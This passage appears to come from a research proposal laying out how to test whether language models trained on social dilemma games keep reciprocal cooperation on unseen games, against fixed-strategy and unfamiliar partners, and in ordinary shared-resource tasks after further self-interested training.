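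Each condition needs several runs, because a small number can easily miss a common failure. In the division games of Piche and colleagues, two of eight runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play. If the true failure rate is one in four, three runs have a 42% chance of showing no failure, and eight runs have a 10% chance. Eight runs in each of ten conditions would mean training 80 models, which is feasible for small models but expensive for large ones.

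The tests would use one-shot, repeated and group dilemmas that did not appear in training, with random payoffs, neutral labels and the cooperative action listed first in half of them. They would also include games in which cooperation benefits nobody, to detect models that have only learned to choose whichever option looks nicer.

In the repeated games, every model would play against a constant cooperator, a constant defector, tit-for-tat and an unfamiliar language model. The two most useful figures are how often each model cooperates after its partner has cooperated and how often after its partner has defected, compared with the control.

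| After cooperation | After defection | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Cooperation has eroded |
| Higher | Higher | Cooperation has become less conditional |
| Same or higher | Lower | The model reciprocates more |
| Both near 50% | Both near 50% | The model may be choosing at random |

A single cooperation rate could hide these differences. If a model cooperates 20 percentage points more often after cooperation and 20 points less often after defection, its average over equal numbers of each would not change.

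The last set of tests would involve ordinary work, with prompts that mention neither points nor cooperation. For example, two agents with different owners might share a server with limited memory, and one could take a single extra step to release memory it no longer needs. The experimenters would compare how often it does this when the other agent needs the memory with how often it does so when no one else is using the server. The difference would measure consideration for the other agent, because an agent that releases unused memory out of habit would do so in both cases.

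Finally, the experimenters would train the models further on such tasks, rewarding each only for its own owner's results, and repeat the tests at intervals. If the models still reciprocated with unfamiliar partners, they would have learned more than a policy for the original game. If their reciprocity disappeared as quickly as cooperation did in models trained only on mathematics, practice in games would have given deployed agents no lasting protection.
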